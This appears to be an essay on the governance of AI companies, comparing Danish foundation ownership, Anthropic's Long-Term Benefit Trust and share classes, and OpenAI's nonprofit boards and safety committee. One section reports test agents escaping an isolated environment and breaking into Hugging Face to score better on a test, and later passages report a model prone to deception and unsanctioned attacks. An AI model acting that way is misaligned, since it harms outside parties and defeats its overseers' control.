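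Business knowledge probably helps, but the people who have it often come from a small circle. In November 2026 the Lundbeck Foundation, which has large stakes in the drug maker Lundbeck and the emergency services company Falck, hired Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, as its chief executive (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). Green chairs Novo Holdings and sits on Lundbeck's board. Such people understand drug companies, but they may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. An AI company's nonprofit would face a similar trade-off, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

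Danish foundations routinely disclose deals with insiders, and very few cases of self-dealing have come to light. Pennsylvania relied more on investigations after something had apparently gone wrong, and had to repeat them. Routine disclosure seems to protect better against insiders enriching themselves, though neither system of public supervision is designed to judge how well a foundation oversees its company.

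### Profits are a poor test of restraint

Most of this research measures whether companies make money or last a long time, so it does not show whether foundations make their companies give up profit to protect outsiders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation intervened because the company was selling too little, and everyone could see from the falling share price that something was wrong. The directors of an AI company's nonprofit may have to intervene while sales and the share price are rising.

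Foundation-owned companies tend to have little debt and a patient owner, so they can more easily delay a product. But Thomsen and colleagues warn that this form of ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own cash flow. OpenAI has relied on outside investors since 2019, so it cannot easily be as patient.

Some evidence also suggests that companies without profit-seeking owners pay more attention to other people's interests. *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) found that German foundation-owned companies used more labour than similar companies. This could mean that they protect jobs at the expense of profit, or just that they are less efficient. In either case, employees can press their own interests from inside the company, while people whom an AI model might harm usually cannot.

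A more relevant study would compare how foundation-owned companies and their competitors deal with dangerous products. Researchers could, for example, examine whether foundation-owned drug companies are quicker than others to report side effects or withdraw a doubtful medicine when it is selling well.

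## Are the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust better placed?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are better protected from financial bias than the OpenAI nonprofit's directors. The OpenAI nonprofit grows richer when OpenAI does, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does with Novo Nordisk, but the LTBT gains nothing when Anthropic grows, because its one share in the company has no claim on the profits. However, the trustees have fewer powers than the directors, and Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule them.

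Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation. In most such companies, only shareholders elect the directors, so a director who often sides with the public may lose their seat. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted directors to have the "accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public benefit when a decision would affect people far beyond Anthropic. It therefore let a separate body choose most of the directors.

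### How the trustees' power works

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported in November that it had raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed, sets out a trust whose influence passes through several hands:

1. The trustees elect new trustees. There are five seats, each with a one-year term. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023.
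2. The trust uses its Class T share to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.
3. The directors oversee the company and can dismiss its chief executive.
4. The executives decide how to build, test and release the Claude models.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop the release of a model they thought was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who would vote against the release. The model could be released before they succeeded. The OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release itself.

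The trustees do get advance notice of some decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops.

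Being notified of a decision does not give the trustees the power to veto it. A Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as able to block major decisions, but according to loops, it would have to do so through its directors. The notice is useful only if the trustees have enough time to speak to those directors before the vote.

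Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially ones about AI's risks and its effects on society, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). They probably learn a good deal this way, since executives have to explain a problem before anyone can advise on it. But the executives largely choose which problems to bring.

### Four seats out of seven, if somebody fills them

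Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred shares, mostly investors, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats and had given three to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps resigned from the fourth in May 2026, and it was still empty when loops described the board on 7 October.

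The vacancy mattered because the charter let the chief executive break ties. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model and the other directors did not, the delay would win by four votes to three with all seven seats filled. With Kreps's seat empty, the vote would be tied at three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could decide it in favour of his own plan. He could not break a tie where he had a conflict of interest, such as in a vote on his own dismissal.

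For at least four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board. In the S-1, Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" directors, which means seats, including empty ones, so another vacancy could have the same effect unless the new charter has changed the rule on ties. The trustees could have avoided most of the gap by keeping a vetted candidate in reserve. OpenAI's board also had empty seats in 2023, but its directors were deadlocked, whereas Anthropic's trustees did not need management's vote to fill the trust's seats.

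### What the founders' share does

The listing created a second special share, this one for the seven co-founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that its purpose was to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
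| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders controls the Class F share's votes. If the founders cannot form a majority, those votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

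Suppose shareholders propose that Anthropic publish more of its safety tests. All Class A holders vote, and 90% of their votes are in favour. If four of the seven founders oppose the proposal, the result is:

For: 90% × 49.9% = 44.9%

Against: 10% × 49.9% + 50.1% = 55.1%

The proposal fails despite overwhelming support from everyone else. If three founders support it, three oppose it and one abstains, the Class F votes also split nine to one, and it passes with 90% of the vote.

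The founders can keep this power while owning little of Anthropic's stock. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into a charitable fund are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the general vote. The Class F share lapses only when fewer than three founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could decide almost any general vote.

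Giving shares to charity does not necessarily create independent voters either. Two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the votes on their Anthropic shares, according to contracts attached to the company's IPO filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

However, the founders cannot use the Class F share to elect the trust's directors. They choose the minority of the board, and the trust chooses the majority. Preferred shareholders elected one director before the listing, but outside investors now control no seat. The change therefore protects the trust's directors from investors while giving the founders more control over the remaining seats.

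### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required percentages, which Anthropic did not publish, would rise as the trust gained more seats.

This secrecy prompted the main early criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked, since they could apparently overrule or abolish it. The missing percentages mattered because a few large investors might have been able to remove the trust quickly if 60% of the votes had been enough, whereas a 95% requirement would have given many small holders a veto.

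In the charter, loops found no provision for overriding the trust, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic published that agreement with the S-1, three years after it set up the trust. Publishing it addresses much of the complaint about secrecy, but not the complaint that other people can override the trustees.

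Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees can overrule the trust only if they act together. Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. Employees have Class E stock, which lets them vote on specified matters, but they lose it if they join a competitor.

There is a good argument for a check like this, because the trustees choose their own successors, and without an override, five people with no stake in the company could ruin it through a foolish mistake. Requiring employees' consent to an override is also reasonable, because they know what is happening inside Anthropic, and many might refuse to weaken the trust if the founders' only reason were profit.

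But employees may be least willing to support the trust when it most needs them, such as if its directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, an employee vote to reinstate him would have passed almost any threshold. Anthropic's staff might be more divided, but they also own shares, and they would have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to resign.

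Early critics worried more about investors. They feared that someone could buy enough shares to overrule the trustees, install managers who would pursue profit, and sell at a higher price. This looks much harder now that all the Class A shares together carry less than half of the general vote, and Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares. The trust is better protected from outside investors than from Anthropic's founders. That is acceptable as long as the founders are as cautious as the trustees, but Anthropic would need the trust most if the founders were less cautious.

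The balance of power should eventually shift towards the trustees. The Class T share never expires, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But five of the seven founders would have to leave before the Class F share lapsed, which could take decades. If the most dangerous decisions about AI come in the next few years, the trustees will face them when their position is weakest.

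### Who the trustees are

In late October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) still reported four members on 19 November.

| Trustee | Joined | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | 2023 | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
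| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve and Nobel laureate in economics |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Astrophysicist at Harvard |

Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation and Stubbs is a professor, so in practice they are part-time trustees. The trust does not have to make public filings, according to loops, so it has no equivalent of the Form 990 and the trustees' hours are hard to establish. Choosing directors takes less time than reviewing models. If each of the four trustees gave one day a month, they would have 48 days a year in total. That might be enough to find a new director and question the existing ones every quarter, but it would leave little time to check the answers. For that, they would need their own staff with access to Anthropic's engineers and test results.

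The S-1 describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and they hold no Anthropic equity, but they may still receive a fee. A fee would be less of a problem than at OpenAI because the other trustees, not Anthropic's executives, decide whether a trustee serves another term. However, terms last only one year, so a trustee who quarrels with the others could be gone within months.

The prospect of a job at the company can also make trustees less independent of management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic had praised his background in law, governance and international affairs when he became a trustee, and there is no reason to think he went easy on the company to get the job. But other trustees now know that such a move is possible, and executives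 are usually paid far more than trustees. A rule that trustees must wait two years before working for Anthropic would remove most of the temptation.

The trustees' expertise has moved away from AI safety, which the S-1 lists first among the fields the trust should cover, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom OpenAI's directors also considered for their board, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. None of the four current trustees made their career in AI safety, although Stubbs uses AI daily in his research and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce work done with it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

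One reply is that trustees pick directors and do not judge models, so they mainly need to be good judges of people and institutions. Bernanke, for example, ran an agency that has to resist political pressure and prepare for rare disasters. But the trust chose executives from software, entertainment, finance and medicine as directors rather than safety specialists, which weakens this reply. Narasimhan has long experience of an industry that must test dangerous products before selling them, but none of the trustees or the directors they elected is an AI safety researcher.

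Jacobin objects to the trustees' links with the US security establishment, since Fontaine runs a leading national security think tank. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence and technology. The S-1 makes clear that these links are part of the design. People with this background may be quicker to recognise how a hostile state could misuse a model, but slower to object when their own government wants to use one. Two of the four trustees have such links, which is a high proportion for a body whose stated concern is all of humanity.

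### What the trust has done since 2023

The original plan gave the trust one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising targets. In any case, Anthropic promised in 2023, the trust would elect a majority within four years. The main steps were:

- **2024.** The trust elects Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, as its first director.
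- **2025.** It elects Hastings.
- **April 2026.** It elects Narasimhan. With Liddell, whom it had chosen earlier in the year, it now has four of seven directors.
- **May 2026.** Kreps resigns, and the trust loses its working majority.
- **July to October 2026.** Bernanke and Stubbs become trustees, and Cuéllar leaves.

The trust met the four-year deadline with more than a year to spare, but fundraising could bring that deadline forward. Anthropic raised money extremely quickly, so the trustees may have been entitled to fill some of their seats well before they did. Their appointees then made up a majority of sitting directors for only about a month before Kreps left.

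The trustees are not publicly known to have opposed management on any decision. They may have agreed with what Anthropic did, or changed its plans in private, as a body with advisory duties normally would. They may also rarely challenge management. They have had little time to act as openly as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025, since they lacked a majority until 2026.

The trustees do have one public outlet, a two-page commentary at the end of the 2026 Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026). The report assesses the company's progress towards five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. If the trustees named a specific failure in their commentary, it would attract attention from journalists, regulators and staff, and the trustees would lose nothing by doing so. They would need information that did not come only from the executives who wrote the rest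 of the report.

### Compared with OpenAI's nonprofit

| | Anthropic's trustees | OpenAI nonprofit's directors |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No Anthropic equity, which does not rule out a fee | $53,494 to $143,702 each in 2024, from related companies |
| Time | Other jobs, and no public return listing hours | Five hours a week, according to the 2024 return |
| Expertise | Health, security, economics and physics | Mainly business, with a computer scientist leading the safety committee |
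| Information | Notice of certain major actions, and requests for advice | Safety chair may attend company board meetings, and the company must lend staff |
| Body's own financial interest | None | 26% of the company when it restructured in 2025 |
| Power of removal | Can remove the directors it elects, a majority of the board | Can remove any director, though shareholders can also remove some |
| Power over model releases | Only through directors | Safety committee can halt them |
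| Public enforcement | No attorney general with charity powers | California and Delaware |

The trustees' clearest advantage is that they have no grants to protect, because Anthropic's charitable shares are in a Public Benefit Fund that is separate from the trust. Before the listing, Kahn reported suggestions that Anthropic could be worth more than $2 trillion, which would make the fund worth about $100 billion. If delaying a model then cut the share price by 2%, the fund would lose $2 billion, but the trustees would not have to cancel any research grants of their own. OpenAI's nonprofit directors have to consider both the fall in share value and the grants they might have to cancel.

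Unlike most of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors, the trustees also don't sit on the board they judge. An Anthropic trustee who thinks a director has been too timid can say so without criticising their own votes. But this separation also means that trustees see less of the company than directors do. Given Hansmann and Thomsen's findings on shared directors in Denmark, having a trustee attend Anthropic's board meetings without a vote might be a useful compromise.

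Having no financial stake does not protect the trust's directors from the company's commercial commitments. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. It had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. If a board slowed sales for safety reasons, the company could lose some of that funding as well as revenue from customers.

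Anthropic could still afford a short delay. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz. If caution cost it a tenth of its revenue for a year, it would lose about $6.8 billion at the third-quarter rate. The trust's directors would find a delay of several years harder to defend, because Anthropic would still have to pay for computing.

The public can hold OpenAI's nonprofit to account more easily than Anthropic's trust. The trust is not a charity, so no attorney general has a general duty to make sure the trustees do their job. California could use the same consumer and nuisance laws against Anthropic as against OpenAI, but it could not use them to make the trustees pay attention. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust agreement instead lets Anthropic enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough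 of the company for long enough. Most of these enforcers would have more reason to complain if the trustees were too strict than if they were too lax.

The listing did open another route. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its interests if they own 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, a $2 million stake is a millionth of the company. A small charity or a few former employees could bring such a case, although courts would defer heavily to the directors' judgement and the suit would not cover the trustees. To hold the trustees to account, Anthropic could copy the Oregon distributor Organically Grown and appoint a separate enforcer, with a right to see the information the trustees receive.

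## Can OpenAI's present boards hold the company to its mission?

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, most directors of the OpenAI nonprofit sit on the company board they are meant to judge. The nonprofit holds special voting shares that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group, and it has mostly appointed its own directors. Only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit on the nonprofit's board but not on OpenAI Group's.

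| Nonprofit director | Background | On OpenAI Group's board? | On the Safety and Security Committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Chief executive of the AI company Sierra | Yes | |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Observer, no vote | Since September 2026 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Named in 2024 |
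| Susan Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon | Observer, no vote | Chair |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general | Yes | Named in 2024 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Yes | Named in 2024 |
| David Vélez | Founder and head of the bank Nubank | Yes | |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes | |

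### One board or two?

OpenAI shares directors between the boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance its mission and commercial success together. The case for this is reasonable. Directors who vote on the company's budget and contracts learn about its plans early, whereas the outside directors of 2022 heard about ChatGPT only after its launch. Separate boards could also give executives conflicting instructions, or executives could tell each board something different.

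The objection is that the same people sit on both sides of every conflict between the two boards. Suppose the company's board approves a contract committing OpenAI to deliver a new model by a fixed date, and the nonprofit's board later has to decide whether this was reckless enough to justify replacing a director. Nine of the nonprofit board's eleven members would be judging their own decision. If removal takes a simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to join them. If the director in question stepped aside from the vote, they would still need four of the remaining eight.

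Not For Private Gain also concluded that if most directors turn out to be loyal to the company, the nonprofit's special votes mainly strengthen those directors against large investors such as Microsoft. Votes that protect the mission from investors can also protect managers from being replaced. The coalition cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such votes partly to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk.

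OpenAI's treatment of Kolter and Christiano weakens its case for so much overlap. Both can attend the company's board meetings as observers, so they can hear the discussions without voting. The agreements with the attorneys general require at least two such directors, and the nonprofit could add more. The Danish foundations' companies had their best returns with one or two shared directors, although this is a correlation and OpenAI is a very different company.

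### A critic joins the board

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for a second separate director. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In announcing the appointment, the Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argued that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance.

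Christiano is prepared to hold OpenAI to its mission. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimates of that risk were roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

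The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that OpenAI appointed Christiano for publicity, because the appointment came during an uproar over safety. The timing does look convenient, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have found an expert with milder opinions, and Christiano is now in a position to contradict OpenAI's account of its own safety work. He has only one vote in eleven, though, and his influence will depend mainly on the committee he joined.

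### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) became a separate oversight body in September 2024, when OpenAI made Kolter its chair and named three other members. Altman left it that year. If all four of the 2024 members have stayed, Christiano is the fifth member, and three of the five also sit on the company's board. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware, they must consider only the mission when they act for the SSC.

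Accounts of the SSC's power over releases differ. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the SSC oversees their decisions. The attorneys general's terms go further and let the SSC require changes or halt a model. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the broadest description, saying that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

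Whether the SSC must approve releases or can only halt them matters most when the committee is late or undecided. Suppose management wants to release a model on Friday, but the SSC has questions that would take two weeks to answer. If the release needs the SSC's approval, it is delayed. If the SSC can only halt releases, the model goes out on Friday unless a majority of the committee's busy members agree in time to stop it. The "effective approval right" in California's memorandum suggests that the release would be delayed, but the unpublished board resolution on the committee's powers may differ.

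Little is known about how the SSC works in practice. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential, but according to Not For Private Gain he has testified that it twice requested a delay. The number of meetings it holds and the hours its members work are not public.

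Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But the SSC could safely publish how many models it reviewed each year, how many it delayed and for how long. Outsiders could then see how often it held management back.

### Five people and 128 pages

A rough calculation supports Not For Private Gain's view that part-time directors need full-time staff and consultants to do the SSC's work. If each of its five members works five hours a week, as OpenAI's tax return listed for outside directors in 2024, reading the two main reports on the break-in at Hugging Face would take most of a member's time for a week. The reports total 128 pages, which would take more than four hours to read at two minutes a page.

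Expertise can save some of that time, and the committee now has two technical specialists instead of one. But Christiano also works as a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict of interest, but he still can't work full time on the SSC.

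OpenAI has also responded by bringing in outsiders. In November 2026 it began placing assessors from four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This could give the SSC evidence that management did not produce, which is largely what Not For Private Gain called for. The assessments would help most if the SSC could choose what the assessors examine and hear from them without executives present. If the assessors work mainly for the company, they would be more like its auditors than the committee's staff.

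Changes inside the company may have made the SSC's job harder. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, a description OpenAI disputes. The article also gave the case for placing specialists alongside the engineers, where they can act on warnings that a central team might file and forget. This may well make the models safer, but part-time directors who could fairly easily question one central team would now have to gather the same information from several groups that also build the systems.

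### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment, which was supposed to be isolated, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to try to do better on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack.

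OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several chances to act earlier:

- **Late May.** A team inside OpenAI notices an agent using the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security alert leads responders to one of the cybersecurity tests. The staff on call advise that it need not stop.
- **5 July.** Responders discover that agents have taken over a supporting system, and shut it down. Cybersecurity tests resume two days later.
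- **11 to 13 July.** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it.
- **19 and 20 July.** A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds that its own agents were probably responsible. It tells the public on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and reports that its incident leaders did not see at the time how significant the agents' behaviour was. If they did not recognise the problem in early July, they had little reason to take it to the SSC.

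The SSC's own part is much less clear than the company's:

| Question | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| When did the SSC learn of the incident? | OpenAI was briefing it by 21 July | The date of the first briefing, and whether it heard about the May and June warnings |
| What did it order? | It oversaw OpenAI's review and received briefings on new controls | Any order, vote or disagreement |
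| What changed? | OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, tightened isolation and extended its monitoring | Whether the SSC asked for any of this, or for more |

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the briefings as regular. A week later it added that it would take the matter to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group after finishing its review. The SSC therefore seems to have been well informed after the break-in, but mostly by OpenAI, whose conduct it had to judge.

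OpenAI made substantial changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the break-in. CyberScoop described a new rule that staff must receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The plan also clarifies which employees may stop a test, but it sets no deadline for telling the SSC. Requiring staff to tell the committee's chair about any serious escape within a day would add almost no burden.

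It would be unfair to expect part-time directors to have spotted the agents themselves. The SSC's best-known power was no use either, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A committee that concentrates on launches can miss dangers that arise during training and testing, months before a launch.

But the SSC also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, and it could have asked, without studying any code, which of the most capable models run without close monitoring. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on the agents its employees used for coding and paid less attention to research. OpenAI says the system it has since introduced would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It is not publicly known whether the SSC had asked about this gap.

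The outside investigation does not settle the question. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and the safety group Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the June decision to let a test continue and everything the SSC did after the break-in. A review of the committee would need a wider scope and an investigator chosen by neither the company nor the SSC's members, perhaps one appointed by the attorneys general.

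### One release and one refusal

The next test came in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities and expanded its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected safety limits better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor, and that the company had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

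If the SSC has the final say on releases, it allowed this model's release less than two months after the break-in. It may have had good reasons, since OpenAI had added safeguards and reported better test results. But Britain's AI Security Institute later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both results can be right. Anyone judging the SSC would want to know which tests it saw and how it interpreted them. The *Safety overview* does not mention the committee, and according to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents.

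Later that month OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that the model was more prone than previous models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. OpenAI made the decision just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, so the company was clearly willing to accept setbacks for the sake of caution.

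Jackson credits OpenAI with the decision, and the SSC is not publicly known to have played any part in it. Managers may have held the model back on their own judgement, or because they expected the SSC to reject it. In the second case, the SSC's power affected the decision without being used. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but the two cases would lead to very different results under managers who cared less about safety.

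### Can staff still warn the directors?

A part-time board needs employees who will tell it what managers leave out. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported their view that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken. The company replied that they had mishandled sensitive information.

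Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the SSC, among others. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that sudden dismissals over conduct that had recently been normal would leave their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI may have had a proper reason to dismiss the employees, since a company that handles dangerous technology has to enforce its rules on information. But the case matters to the SSC whichever side is right, because safety staff are one of its few sources of information besides management, and they would stop telling it what they know if they were afraid. The SSC could ask an independent lawyer to examine the dismissals and then tell employees plainly what they may bring to the committee. It is not publicly known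 whether the SSC replied.

### Directors with stakes in OpenAI's partners

OpenAI describes every director except Altman as independent. The *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing largely on evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, lists interests that complicate this:

- **Cerebras.** OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with this chip company about two months after the October 2025 agreement with California. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hold shares in it.
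- **Helion.** Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in this fusion company, which has discussed selling power to OpenAI.
- **Sierra.** Taylor runs this company, which is one of OpenAI's official partners.

The campaign puts Altman's stakes at more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It calls this self-dealing but includes no reply from the directors, and the holdings alone do not prove the charge. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing and electricity, which few companies can supply, and an early investor in AI is likely to own shares in some of them. The charge depends on whether the directors disclosed their interests, who negotiated the price of each deal, and whether anyone with a stake voted.

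A director can gain far more from a stake in a company that does business with OpenAI than from a director's fee. If a director owns 0.5% of a supplier and a contract with OpenAI raises the supplier's value by $4 billion, the director gains $20 million. That is more than 140 times the $140,000 that several OpenAI directors received in 2024.

If a director with a stake in a supplier discloses it and leaves the room, the others can still judge the supplier's contract fairly. Recusal works less well for decisions that affect a supplier indirectly. If OpenAI trained fewer large models for safety reasons, it would need fewer chips and less power, which would be bad for Cerebras and Helion. Nobody would normally treat a vote on safety as a deal with a chip company, so a director with shares in one might see no reason to step aside. This is a particular concern with D'Angelo's holding, because OpenAI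 named him to the SSC. The SSC could set a stricter rule than the rest of the board and bar its members from owning shares in any major supplier.

The agreements with the attorneys general provide some protection. Directors who are not independent, including Altman, may not sit on the OpenAI Group committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. But Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the company's board would be too lenient in deciding who counts as independent.

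### What a stock market listing would change

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI has filed its first paperwork for a listing, which could come as soon as 2027. Dina saw the appointment of Vélez and Vince in July 2026 as preparation for the listing. Both know how to run large regulated companies, which will be useful to a listed OpenAI. They joined both of OpenAI's boards, which increased the overlap between the two.

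A stock market listing would not transfer control of OpenAI to the public. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) presented the nonprofit's ability to sell its stake and keep control as a risk for investors, who would be buying into a company whose controlling owner must put its mission before the share price. That ability is mostly an advantage for the mission, although selling shares would also make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

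Stock exchanges usually require most directors to be independent, but they exempt companies in which one holder has more than half the votes for the board. OpenAI Group would probably qualify for that exemption, so the attorneys general's requirement of an independent majority would still matter after a listing.

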